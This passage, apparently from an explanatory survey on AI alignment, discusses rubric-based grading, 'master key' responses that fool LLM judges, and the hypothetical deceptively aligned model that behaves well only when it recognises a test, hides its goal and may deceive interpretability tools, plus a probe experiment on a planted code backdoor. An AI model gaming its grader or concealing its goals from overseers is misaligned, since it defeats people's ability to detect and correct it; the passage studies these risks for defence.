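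The designers still have to know what to write in the rubric. "Book a restaurant where Alice likes to eat" would have seemed a sensible criterion before the pandemic, and a grader would have kept applying it afterwards. Rubrics therefore need the same complete coverage as the assistants in recursive reward modelling. A broad principle such as "arrange the meeting as Alice would prefer" covers more situations but leaves more to the grader's judgement.

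It is unclear whether rubrics or written reasoning make rewards transfer better to new tasks. The survey's results show that developers can use rubrics where they have no automatic check, but they do not show that graders stay accurate when conditions change. For agents in real use, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and reward models that score each step of a solution. Step-by-step scoring has worked mainly in mathematics and coding, where individual steps can often be checked.

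A policy can also exploit the grader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found "master key" responses that cause language-model judges to give false approvals, and trained reward models that resist them. This resistance is useful, but a policy under strong optimisation may find other responses that fool the grader.

### A model that behaves well only in training

Even if AI-assisted evaluation gave every answer in training the right score, the policy could still have the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical systems, both intelligent and knowledgeable. One does its task as the designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well for as long as that serves its goal.

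If both systems give the same answer $y$ to every training input $x$, any reward $r(x,y)$ is the same for both. No comparison of their answers on those inputs can then change the odds, whether the judge is a person, a panel of critics or a perfect reward model. In CoinRun, by contrast, one well-chosen comparison could favour the coin reward by 19 to 1.

More varied training is also less reliable against a deceptive model than it was in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent wasn't hiding its goal, so it ran past the coin as soon as the researchers moved it. A deceptive model would behave well in any situation it recognised as a test. To expose its goal, developers would need a test that it mistook for a real opportunity to pursue that goal.

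Shah and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't claim that training usually produces such a model. They expect a network's built-in tendencies to make one of the two outcomes much more likely, but current theory can't predict which. They also think designers might exploit a weakness in the deceptive model. It would have no reason to deceive people unless it had information that its plans aren't what they want, so that information must be somewhere in the network, even if none of the model's answers reveal it.

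Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity, and might find the policy's knowledge there directly. Developers could then prefer models that behave well for the right reasons. AI-assisted evaluation might reach the same knowledge another way. An evaluator that shares some of the policy's weights or internal activity may have access to whatever the policy knows, and developers can reward it for exposing bad behaviour. In debate, for instance, a model earns reward by credibly demonstrating flaws in its opponent's actions.

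Shah and colleagues respond that training may instead produce a model that also deceives the interpretability tools. Assisted evaluation raises a similar worry, because an evaluator that shares the policy's knowledge may also share its goal, and so have the same incentive to conceal the policy's flaws. Rewarding the evaluator for finding flaws works against this, but only if the judge can verify what it reports.

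Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it can be to validate a detector. They tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such a probe had worked well on a model that other researchers trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, scoring 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. But it did little better than chance at detecting incorrect programs from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' own policy. That policy may have had no internal representation of the errors, so the result isn't evidence of concealment. It does show that a probe that detects a deliberately planted fault may miss one that arises during training.

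How developers use a detector also matters. Suppose half of all candidate models are deceptive, and a detector passes 95% of honest models but only 10% of deceptive ones. A model that passes then has about a 10% chance of being deceptive. If developers also train models to pass, and the detector comes to pass 95% of deceptive models too, the chance returns to 50%. Keeping the detector out of training preserves more of its value. But if developers discard each model that fails and train another until one passes, they are still selecting for models that pass, whether honest or not.
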